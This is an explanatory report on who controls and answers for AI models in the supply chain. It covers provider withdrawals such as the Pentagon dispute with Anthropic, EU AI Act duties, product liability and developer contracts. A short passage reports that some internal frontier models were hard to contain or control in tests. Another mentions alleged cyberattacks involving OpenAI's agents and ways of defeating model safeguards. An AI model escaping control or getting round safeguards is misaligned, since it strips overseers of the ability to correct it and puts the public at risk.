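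The two courts' views of the technology are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Anthropic cannot change a model that the Pentagon has already installed, but it trains the next one, and a customer who wants the improvements has to accept the rest of the design. Testing before installation would catch an obvious refusal to do a task but could miss a subtle one. So the provider keeps influence over the Pentagon, though much less than it has over an ordinary API customer. The lease explainer's developer, for example, has no installed copy and cannot inspect a replacement, and the provider can stop the service the day it decides to.

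The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. It argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is true, and any organisation that depends on an API should consider it. But it is a weaker reason for excluding one supplier, because it applies to every supplier with a usage policy. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk by being "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. Usage policies are among the few tools providers have for limiting high-risk uses, and the ruling gives companies that sell to the military a reason to weaken them.

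Anthropic's customers suffered too, although Anthropic had not cut anyone off. Some agencies blocked Claude the same day, while the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Trade associations told the California court that contracts had been cancelled and that members did not know what to do with products that already contained work done with Claude.

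Judge Lin suspended the measures before her in March, but the appeals court refused to do the same in April. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in military supply during a conflict. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work, so a developer who sells a Claude-based invoice reader to a defence contractor may have to move it to another model.

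### When the power to withdraw makes people safer

The power to switch off a model makes an API safer only if somebody is prepared to use it. If a provider discovers that a single prompt reliably gets its model to attack hospital networks, and no other available model can do this, it should switch the model off immediately, even if thousands of invoice-reading programs stop working too. Clerks can type in invoices for a week, but the hospitals may have no other protection.

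The case for withdrawal gets weaker as either part of that example changes. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of defeating safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would have scored very low on added ability, since much weaker models could do the same things. If so, taking Fable offline denied attackers almost nothing. The government may have known something it did not disclose, or may have thought a short pause was justified while it checked. The pause did lead to a better classifier, though Anthropic could probably have added one without 18 days of lost access.

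A provider often has milder options than withdrawing a model completely. It can block one user, stop one kind of request or send doubtful requests to a weaker model. If a new version misreads documents, for example by confusing the day and month in lease dates, the provider can restore the previous version while it fixes the new one. Complete withdrawal is the right choice when these measures fail or would take too long.

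Whoever decides to block or withdraw access to a model should have to explain why. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained in June that officials were choosing who got new models with "No law. No process. No oversight." Providers deserve similar criticism when they cut off a customer for business reasons with less than a week's notice. A rule that allowed immediate withdrawal for a documented safety emergency, and required fair notice otherwise, would keep most of the safety benefit and make withdrawals much less arbitrary. Someone outside the company would need to check that the emergencies were genuine.

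### Models that nobody outside can use

A company can avoid having to withdraw a model by never offering it. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could release its strongest models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only.

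A good safety argument for keeping a model internal is that outsiders cannot trick it into helping with an attack and competitors cannot train a copy on its answers. The argument works best when the danger comes from what outsiders would ask the model to do. It is much less convincing when the developers themselves struggle to control the model, since they would keep using it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that struggles to control its model should also restrict its own use, or stop using the model until it can control it.

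Internal use also leaves the capability with one company, which can have the model write software, look for security flaws and help build the next model while its competitors and customers work with something weaker. Network defenders lose a tool that might have found their flaws first, and independent researchers cannot look for faults that the company has missed. This would matter little to the lease explainer's developer but a great deal to a security firm or a rival laboratory. Nobody outside could easily tell how large the gap had become, because the model would have no customers who knew what they were missing and could complain, as Fable's did when it went offline.

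Releasing a model to a limited group, as with Mythos 5, helps some defenders and lets a few outsiders look for problems. But the company and the government choose those outsiders, and they are unlikely to include a small firm. Testing by a public body would reach further. Anthropic has offered the American government early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before broad release. It is unclear whether officials could also test a model that Anthropic never intends to release. If companies start keeping their best models to themselves, governments should test a model when a company begins using it widely in its own work.

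### What a small developer can prepare

The cheapest way to prepare for losing access is to keep the original documents, instructions, schema and test set outside the provider's systems, since a move to another provider requires all of them. Storing them costs at most a few dollars a month. If a landlord's index of 4,000 leases existed only in an OpenAI account and OpenAI suspended that account, the landlord would lose the index and have to rebuild it from the original files.

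The next safeguard is a tested alternative model from the same provider, which requires no new contract and little new code. In June 2026, a developer using Fable 5 could have switched to an older Claude model within minutes. This doesn't help if the developer's account is suspended or an order covers the whole company, so the developer also needs an account with a second provider. Opening one is usually free, but adapting the code might take a day or two, because providers handle PDFs, schemas and errors differently. The developer should use the second account for a little routine work, to find any identity check or low request limit before an emergency.

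Testing costs far more for some applications than for others. The invoice reader's 300-page test costs less than $10 to run even on Fable 5.2, and ordinary code can mark the results. A tested fallback is clearly worth paying for in this case. If the company receives 1,000 invoices a week and a clerk paid $30 an hour needs two minutes to type in each one, 18 days without the software would cost about $2,600 in wages.

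For the lease explainer, having an adviser read 200 answers from a second model costs $1,000. A fallback pays for itself when

yearly cost of the fallback < chance of a shutdown that year × days it would last × loss per day

With a 5% chance each year of an 18-day shutdown, the developer loses an average of 0.9 days a year, so spending the $1,000 is worthwhile only if each lost day costs more than about $1,100. Few one-person applications earn that much in a day. But the 5% is a guess, and the developer will have to test a replacement anyway when the current model is retired. Testing it early mostly brings the expense forward, although the replacement may change before anyone needs it.

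A downloaded open-weight model offers the strongest protection, but keeping it running is expensive. If a suitable computer rents for $3 an hour, running it all year costs about $26,000, while renting it for an 18-day emergency costs about $1,300. The invoice reader could process each day's invoices in one batch, and at two hours a day this would cost $108 over the 18 days. The developer must set up and test the model beforehand, which could take a beginner several days. Using the same model through a hosting company is easier, but the host can also cut off the developer.

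A small developer is unlikely to negotiate a longer notice period with OpenAI or Anthropic, but can avoid promising customers more than the provider promises. A contract that guarantees the CV ranker will work 99.9% of the time allows less than nine hours of interruption a year, and an 18-day shutdown would reduce availability to about 95%. In an hour or two, a lawyer should be able to draft a clause that covers withdrawal by a provider or government and requires the developer to tell employers before changing the model. Some employers may ask for a lower price in return.

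Switching automatically to another model is convenient for invoices but risky for the CV ranker. If access fails after the software has scored 150 of 300 applicants, a second model may score the rest more harshly, and people would lose interviews because they applied later. The developer should run all 300 through the new model, which costs very little, or let the recruiter read them. While the model is unavailable, the lease explainer can still search the lease for the word "deposit", show the tenant the clauses it finds and give her the number of a housing advice line.

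## What does the law require of model providers and application developers?

Contracts settle what a developer can expect from a model provider, while legislation and the courts settle most of what each of them owes to everyone else. The most detailed law on the subject is the European Union's AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act covers AI systems whose output people use in the EU, so a developer in Ohio who sells the CV ranker to an employer in Paris has to comply.

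The Act calls anyone who develops an AI system and offers it under their own name a "provider". The developer of the CV ranker is therefore the provider of a system, and OpenAI or Anthropic is the provider of the model inside it.

### The dates now in force

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. The main change for developers was a delay to the rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready.

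| Rule | Who has to comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | Model provider | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before then |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Application developer | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated text | Application developer | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for applications already on the market |
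| High-risk duties for recruitment and other listed uses | Application developer and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Manufacturer and deployer | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk application already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its developer significantly changes its design. If it is meant for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A single sale before the 2027 deadline is enough to exempt later sales of the same version. The CV ranker's developer therefore has a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would improve the software.

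The protection may not last long, because the model provider will eventually retire the model and a regulator could treat its replacement as a significant change. In June 2026 the European Commission was still writing guidelines on the related question of when a modification is "substantial", according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

### What a model provider has to tell developers

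The provider of a general-purpose model must keep one set of documents for regulators and another for developers. The European Commission's up-to-date text of *Article 53* requires the documents for regulators to include the results of the model's evaluation. The documents for developers must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal duties.

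artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the developers' set, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and size, the formats and maximum length of its input, and the type and origin of its training data. The maximum length would help the lease explainer's developer decide whether the model can take a whole lease. But the list does not include test results, so a developer could receive everything on it and still not know how often the model misreads a date or whether it gives women's CVs lower scores. The developer could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without such results, and the provider could reply that the same article protects its trade secrets.

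Makers of open-weight models don't have to prepare either set of documents if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A developer who thinks a provider has broken these rules can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks for a reasoned explanation and, where possible, evidence. The Commission keeps complaints confidential but does not accept anonymous ones. A one-person business may still hesitate to complain about a provider that could close its account.

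### When changing a model makes a developer its provider

Fine-tuning changes a model because it continues the model's training on new examples, while writing a system prompt or adding a search index leaves the model unchanged. The law firm CMS's guide *General-purpose AI models* explains that a person who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if its generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. The Commission's guidelines use the computing power used for the modification as a rough test. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, gives the threshold as one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

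Engineers estimate the computing power for training as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the test comes down to comparing tokens. If the maker trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a developer would reach the threshold at 5 trillion. The 50,000 one-page invoices from the earlier example, at 1,800 tokens each for the page and the correct answer, come to 90 million. The developer would need about 55,000 times as much text to become a model provider.

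### Which of the three applications is high-risk?

The Act classifies applications by their purpose, so the same model can be used in both a high-risk application and an almost unregulated one. The list of high-risk uses includes software that analyses and filters job applications or evaluates candidates, as the CV ranker does.

The AI Act makes an exception for software that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as turning CVs into a standard format. The exception does not cover software that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them. A developer who has the model extract degrees and dates, then ranks applicants with ordinary code, might fall outside Anthropic's rules on high-risk use. But the AI Act probably still applies, because the application as a whole evaluates applicants. A developer who relies on the exception has to write down the reasons before launch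 and register the application in an EU database.

The invoice reader is not on the list, and its developer and the company that uses it have almost no obligations under the Act beyond taking measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus made clear that they don't have to guarantee a particular level of understanding.

The lease explainer isn't on the list either, although its mistakes can cost a tenant much more. The list covers AI that helps judges or arbitrators interpret the law, so a version sold to a body that decides deposit disputes could be high-risk. When a tenant uses it herself, the developer mainly has to tell her that she is dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and mark the generated text so that other software can identify it as AI-generated. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm COBALT.

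The reasoning seems to be that an applicant can't choose whether an employer uses the CV ranker, while a tenant can decide not to use the lease explainer. The distinction is sensible, but it does little to protect a tenant who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Anthropic's usage policy is considerably stricter here than the AI Act.

An organisation can also become responsible for a high-risk application that it did not build. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name on the application, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third condition could apply to an employer who sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. The employer would then have the same duties as the CV ranker's developer, perhaps without realising it.

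The chatbot's maker would normally have to help the employer by supplying technical documents, describing known failures and giving access for testing. But it doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms might be enough, so many makers will probably add one.

### What the CV ranker's developer has to produce

Punzi and colleagues base their checklist for recruitment software on seven technical requirements in the Act. The table shows how these requirements apply to a lone developer who uses someone else's model.

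| Requirement | What the developer produces | What the model provider would need to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A list of ways the ranking could harm applicants, and what the developer has done about each | Known failures of the model |
| Data quality | A test set of CVs that resembles the people likely to apply | Where the training data came from and how the provider selected it |
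| Technical documentation | The design, instructions, scoring method and test results | The model's architecture, version and limits |
| Records | An automatic log of each ranking | The exact version behind each answer |
| Information for employers | Instructions, accuracy figures and known weaknesses | Conditions in which the model becomes unreliable |
| Human oversight | A way for recruiters to see the evidence and overrule the ranking | Help in explaining individual scores |
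| Accuracy, robustness and security | Error rates and tests with odd layouts and hidden instructions | Warning before the model changes |

A developer who just calls a finished model can argue for a lighter version of the data requirement. The Act's main data rules apply only to the test set if nobody trains a model while developing a high-risk system, and this developer trains nothing. A regulator might answer that somebody trained the model, and that the developer chose to use it.

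The developer has administrative duties as well. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the list, which includes keeping logs, assessing whether the application conforms to the law, signing a declaration, adding the CE mark found on many European products, registering the application and correcting faults. The developer also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the application after launch. For recruitment software, the developer carries out the conformity assessment without needing an outside inspector's approval.

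The Omnibus makes the paperwork easier for small firms. The Commission must create a simplified form for the technical documentation, and small and medium-sized companies can use a simpler quality management system if they are not tied to other companies. The Commission must also publish a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the high-risk rules start. These changes do not lower the standard the CV ranker must meet.

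The computing needed to test for bias can be cheap. The developer may use sensitive information about real people, such as their ethnicity, only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, so invented CVs are a sensible starting point. Suppose the developer writes 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical within each pair except for the applicant's name, and each CV takes 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, scoring all 2,000 CVs costs $12. Most of the effort goes into writing realistic CVs and working out why any scores differ.

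The items in the table's last column are harder to obtain, and the Omnibus tries to fix this. From December 2027, the CV ranker's developer and the model provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the developer needs to comply fully. The amended article names suppliers of an "AI model", and authorities can fine either side for breaking it. According to a law firm's note, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these terms first appeared in the final negotiations and were not in any EU institution's opening position.

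This is an improvement for developers, but a lone developer has little bargaining power and will probably be offered a standard agreement to accept with a click. The article defines the required help by the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which is open to much dispute. It also does not require providers to sell access for recruitment, so a provider that finds the duty too burdensome could ban that use. The European Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but companies would be free to ignore them.

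The written-agreement rule exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. A developer can download an open-weight general-purpose model from a public website without contacting its maker, and it is unclear whether accepting the licence would count as the required agreement.

The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A developer with a turnover of €200,000 risks at most €6,000, while a model provider with a turnover of €20 billion risks up to €600 million for failing to make the written agreement. An order to take the CV ranker off the market would harm the small developer far more than the fine.

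Supervision is also divided. If a model provider sells its own CV ranker, the AI Office supervises both the model and the ranker. If an independent developer builds a ranker on the same model, a national authority supervises the ranker and the AI Office supervises only the model. A national official who finds biased rankings may need the AI Office's help to learn whether the model caused them.

### What the employer has to do

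The employer that uses the CV ranker also has its own duties from December 2027. According to *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the employer must follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, make sure the input data is suitable, monitor the tool, and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. Before using a high-risk system on its own staff, for instance to rank candidates for promotion, an employer must tell them and their representatives (European Commission, *Article 26*).

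Deployers, including employers, must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, according to a passage that Blue Note Logic reproduces. A rejected job applicant can also ask the employer for a meaningful explanation of the tool's part in the decision, but the employer can only pass on what the developer can explain.

### Who has to report serious incidents?

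The developer of a high-risk application must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The term covers deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by the CV ranker could qualify. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the rules that make recruitment software high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the CV ranker's developer probably has nothing to report before then.

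Providers of models with systemic risk must instead report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Providers of less powerful models have no equivalent duty under the Act.

If the lease explainer wrongly told 500 tenants that they had no claim to their deposits, the AI Act would not require its developer to report the error to anyone. Even for high-risk applications, the duty to report depends on someone noticing the harm. An employer who finds a serious incident has to inform the developer, but a recruiter who sees only the shortlist may never find one.

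### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act allows authorities to fine companies, but it does not entitle an injured person to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

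The maker of a defective component can be liable together with the maker of the finished product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. A model can be such a component. For example, an application might read hospital letters and tell patients which tablets to take. If a fault in the model made it read 5 mg as 50 mg, a patient who was poisoned as a result could sue both the application's developer and the model provider. The provider would have a good defence if the fault lay in the developer's code.

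Courts can also make proof easier. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider how people could foreseeably use it and whether it can acquire new features after release (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). This matters for applications whose underlying model can change after release.

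However, the directive would rarely help the people whom the three sample applications are most likely to harm. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data never used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. A company that overpays a supplier, a tenant who loses a deposit and an applicant who loses an interview would usually have to rely on other laws.

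The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, which could have helped the tenant and the applicant. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The applicant can still use national discrimination law, and the tenant can try a claim for negligence or breach of contract, but the companies hold the evidence both would need.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself. She would have to sue under the country's existing product liability law, which the court should interpret in line with the directive as far as it can. A developer who sells across Europe therefore needs to check each country's law.

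### How American law divides responsibility

The United States has no federal statute that divides duties along the supply chain as the AI Act does. State laws mostly address either the models or their applications. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer who only sends requests to such a model has no duties under this law, and a badly ranked CV does not count as a critical safety incident.

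Laws on automated hiring focus on employers and the companies that screen applicants for them. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and it requires them to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, can treat a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, so the state's discrimination law could cover the CV ranker's developer. Another California statute prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

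The leading case on hiring tools is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley said that he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software platform, and that its screening tools discriminated against him. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that the software allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but a developer can no longer assume that only the employer could be held liable.

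When AI products give wrong advice, courts and regulators have looked first to the company that offers the product. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's refund rules for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The US Federal Trade Commission reached a $193,000 settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. That case is especially relevant to the lease explainer's developer, because an exaggerated advertisement could cause trouble even if most of the explainer's answers are right.

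Courts have occasionally allowed claims against the company behind the model. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had killed himself to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot he had used. The judge also let her proceed against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component. But Google had allegedly helped integrate its model into the application, which goes beyond selling access through an API. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish how far a model provider's liability extends.

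*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* was filed on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing very capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about safety. The complaint follows alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's own agents and models. Because it concerns what a provider does with its own models, it does not directly test the division of responsibility between providers and developers, and it has little bearing on an error in a customer's lease explainer. A ruling on what counts as adequate monitoring could still influence later cases about misuse through an API.

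The AI LEAD Act, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make developers of AI systems liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The person who builds the lease explainer could plausibly be a developer or a deployer, since she designs one AI system while using another. The bill would also restrict contracts that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to deployers.

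### What the contract shifts to the developer

Until legislators restrict such terms, contracts largely determine who ultimately pays. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for using the outputs and checking that they are accurate enough. OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation, but otherwise provides them "as is". If a model error caused an invoice reader to return the wrong total, OpenAI would probably not have breached that promise.

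Each side also gives an indemnity, a promise to cover the other's costs if a third party brings certain claims. The developer's is much broader, covering legal fees and other costs from any claim related to its application, while OpenAI's covers claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, records that OpenAI reworded the customer's indemnity in May 2026.

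OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend its indemnity to claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, with six exceptions. One exception removes the protection if the customer modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere. Nearly every application does that, so a developer should ask a lawyer before relying on this indemnity. It would not help with a wrong answer about a deposit, because that is not an intellectual property claim.

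The agreement also caps most liability at what the customer paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months. With some exceptions, it excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows this exclusion was still in the terms in August 2026. The cap protects both sides but does not apply to indemnities, and the developer's indemnity is more likely to matter.

Suppose the lease explainer answers 10,000 questions a year for $1,300, and 40 tenants each lose a $1,500 deposit because of a fault in the model. If they sue the developer and win, she owes them $60,000. She could normally recover no more than $1,300 from OpenAI, and only if she proved that OpenAI had broken the agreement. If the tenants sued OpenAI instead and won, OpenAI could ask her to cover the $60,000 and its legal fees.

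These terms do not bind the tenants, who never agreed to them. The Product Liability Directive also prevents a company from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, but it leaves businesses largely free to divide the cost among themselves. In the example of the misread tablets, the patient could recover everything from the model provider, which could then try to reclaim the money from the developer under the indemnity. If the developer is a one-person business, it may be unable to pay, and the provider then bears the loss.

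The developer can in turn shift some of the risk to an employer. Their contract can cap her liability for the CV ranker at a year's fees and require the employer to review the rankings according to the instructions. A large employer may refuse these terms or ask for an indemnity of its own. The developer should then compare what she would owe the employer under that indemnity with what the model provider has promised her, because she will have to pay any difference herself.

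## Where should responsibility for an application's safety sit?

Under model providers' contracts, a one-person business can owe tenants $60,000 for a fault in a model it could not inspect. Those contracts reflect bargaining power, which is a poor guide to who should be responsible. Responsibility includes both preventing harm and paying for the harm that still happens. A lone developer may be the best person to prevent a wrong answer about a deposit but have no money to compensate the tenant.

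### The case for the model provider

A provider can fix a fault once for everybody. If a model confuses 5 and 6 on badly lit pages, better training improves every invoice-reading application that uses it. Otherwise, thousands of application developers each have to find the fault and work around it. The provider also has more money and engineers than most of its customers, and only it can change the model. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies tend to find that the companies that develop AI can prevent harm most cheaply. An operator can do less to prevent harm when the AI acts more independently or when the AI's developer knows much more about it.

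That paper is about catastrophes, and the argument is weaker for ordinary applications. A provider cannot train a model in a way that makes a recruiter read the CVs at the bottom of a list. A provider responsible for every use would also protect itself, perhaps by banning hiring and housing applications or by approving each one in advance, as OpenAI did until 2022. Large customers could negotiate exceptions, but a lone developer probably could not. Making the provider responsible for everything would therefore give it even more control over what other people may build.

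### The case for the developer and the deployer

The developer and the deployer decide what the model is used for. The developer of the lease explainer knows that many users have no lawyer, and decides whether the tool quotes clauses or gives advice. The employer decides whether a low rank leads to a second look or a rejection. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes that regulators have to treat the business using the AI as primarily responsible, because it governs the service in which the AI acts. If only the provider were responsible, a developer could pick the cheapest model, skip the testing and blame the provider for the results.

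Contracts already mostly place responsibility on users. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service and found that they make users responsible for an AI agent's output, however much the agent did on its own.

Making developers responsible for an application's safety does not enable them to fix the model. A developer who tests 300 invoices can discover that the model misreads 2% of them, but can't retrain it. The developer can add checks or switch models, but neither helps the provider's other customers. A provider that is not held responsible for such errors also has less reason to look for them.

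### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a principle from Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law, that liability should fall on the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Economists call this party the least-cost avoider. When several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule that exempts one of them from all liability encourages that party to do too little to prevent it.

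Suppose a defect in a model is expected to cause a total of €100,000 of harm across 1,000 applications. The provider can spend €20,000 on a fix that removes 60% of the harm, which leaves €40,000. Each developer can also spend €50 on a check that removes 70% of the harm left in their application. If all 1,000 developers run the check after the fix, they spend €50,000 to prevent only €28,000 of harm.

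The result changes if a few applications cause most of the harm. Suppose 100 high-stakes applications account for 80% of the harm, both before and after the fix. Checking those 100 would cost €5,000 and prevent €22,400 of the remaining harm.

| Measures | Cost | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's fix only | €20,000 | €60,000 | €40,000 |
| Checks on all 1,000 applications only | €50,000 | €70,000 | €20,000 |
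| Fix, then checks on all 1,000 | €70,000 | €88,000 | €18,000 |
| Checks on the 100 high-stakes applications only | €5,000 | €56,000 | €51,000 |
| Fix, then checks on the 100 | €25,000 | €82,400 | €57,400 |

The best combination needs both the provider and some developers to act, so making one side pay for all the harm would lose part of the gain. If the provider paid for it all, the 100 developers would have no financial reason to spend €50 each. If the developers paid for it all, the provider would have no direct reason to spend €20,000 on the fix. No single developer would buy the fix either, because it would save even a high-stakes developer at most €480.

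In practice, nobody knows these figures in advance, and the provider may not know which applications are high-stakes. Lists of sensitive uses, such as hiring and housing, are a rough substitute. The calculation also counts every euro equally, although losing €1,000 hurts a tenant much more than a large company. The principle helps decide who should prevent harm, but even the best combination leaves €17,600 of harm that is too expensive to prevent, and the principle doesn't help decide who should pay for it.

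### Dividing responsibility by control

The third position gives each party responsibility for the risks it can control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes allocating liability according to a party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. These two tests can point to different parties, as they do with the lone developer.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers: choosing what the system should optimise, training it, building it into a product, giving it instructions, and watching for harm afterwards. At each layer, a court would ask whether the party involved made its own choice, whether that choice contributed to a foreseeable kind of harm, and how large the party's share of responsibility should be.

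Hilbert compares a model to a die. The maker of a fair die chooses which rolls are possible, though not any particular roll. A provider therefore can't escape responsibility merely because nobody at the company chose the words of a harmful answer. If the maker knows that an unlikely run of rolls would cause damage, a clear warning may shift responsibility to the user.

This is a sensible way to sort out who did what, but it is much less help in setting each party's share of responsibility. If a model misreads a table of deductions and the lease explainer's developer has left out the check that would have caught the error, Hilbert's questions identify both parties but do not show whether the split should be 70–30 or 40–60. Hilbert acknowledges that each company's contribution is difficult to prove. Colorado courts will have to try anyway in some discrimination cases, because a 2026 law there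 divides fault between developers and deployers, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

Preventive duties are easier to divide than damages, because they do not need percentages.

| Problem | Who should act first | What others can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads digits in photographs | Model provider | The developer adds arithmetic checks |
| The lease explainer ignores local housing law | Application developer | The provider publishes the model's known weaknesses |
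| A recruiter rejects people without reading their CVs | Employer | The developer shows which CVs nobody has opened |
| The model changes without warning | Model provider or host | The developer reruns the test set |

### Engineers who expect someone else to act

Dividing responsibility works only if each party accepts its part. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many acknowledged that AI could cause harm but thought that preventing it was someone else's job. One said "I didn't make the gun," comparing his work to making the equipment that makes pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels.

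Another engineer built machine-translation demonstrations from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying software, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias in the translations. He thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality services to the defence industry was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers.

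Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes with modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the others. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but they argue that it also encourages engineers to treat the people a system affects as somebody else's responsibility. The engineers tended to think that people had more control the closer they worked to the final use, yet even those who worked close to it often passed responsibility on to others.

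There were exceptions. A team building a body scanner scanned its own members and discussed how it felt. An engineer asked to track garment workers watched the client's videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. In both cases the engineers had seen or felt for themselves how the system would affect people. This suggests that the lease explainer's developer would learn more from watching ten tenants use it than from filling in a checklist.

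The interviews predate ChatGPT and cannot show how common these attitudes are. Later evidence is thin. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, found relatively little work on supply chains. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the danger as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

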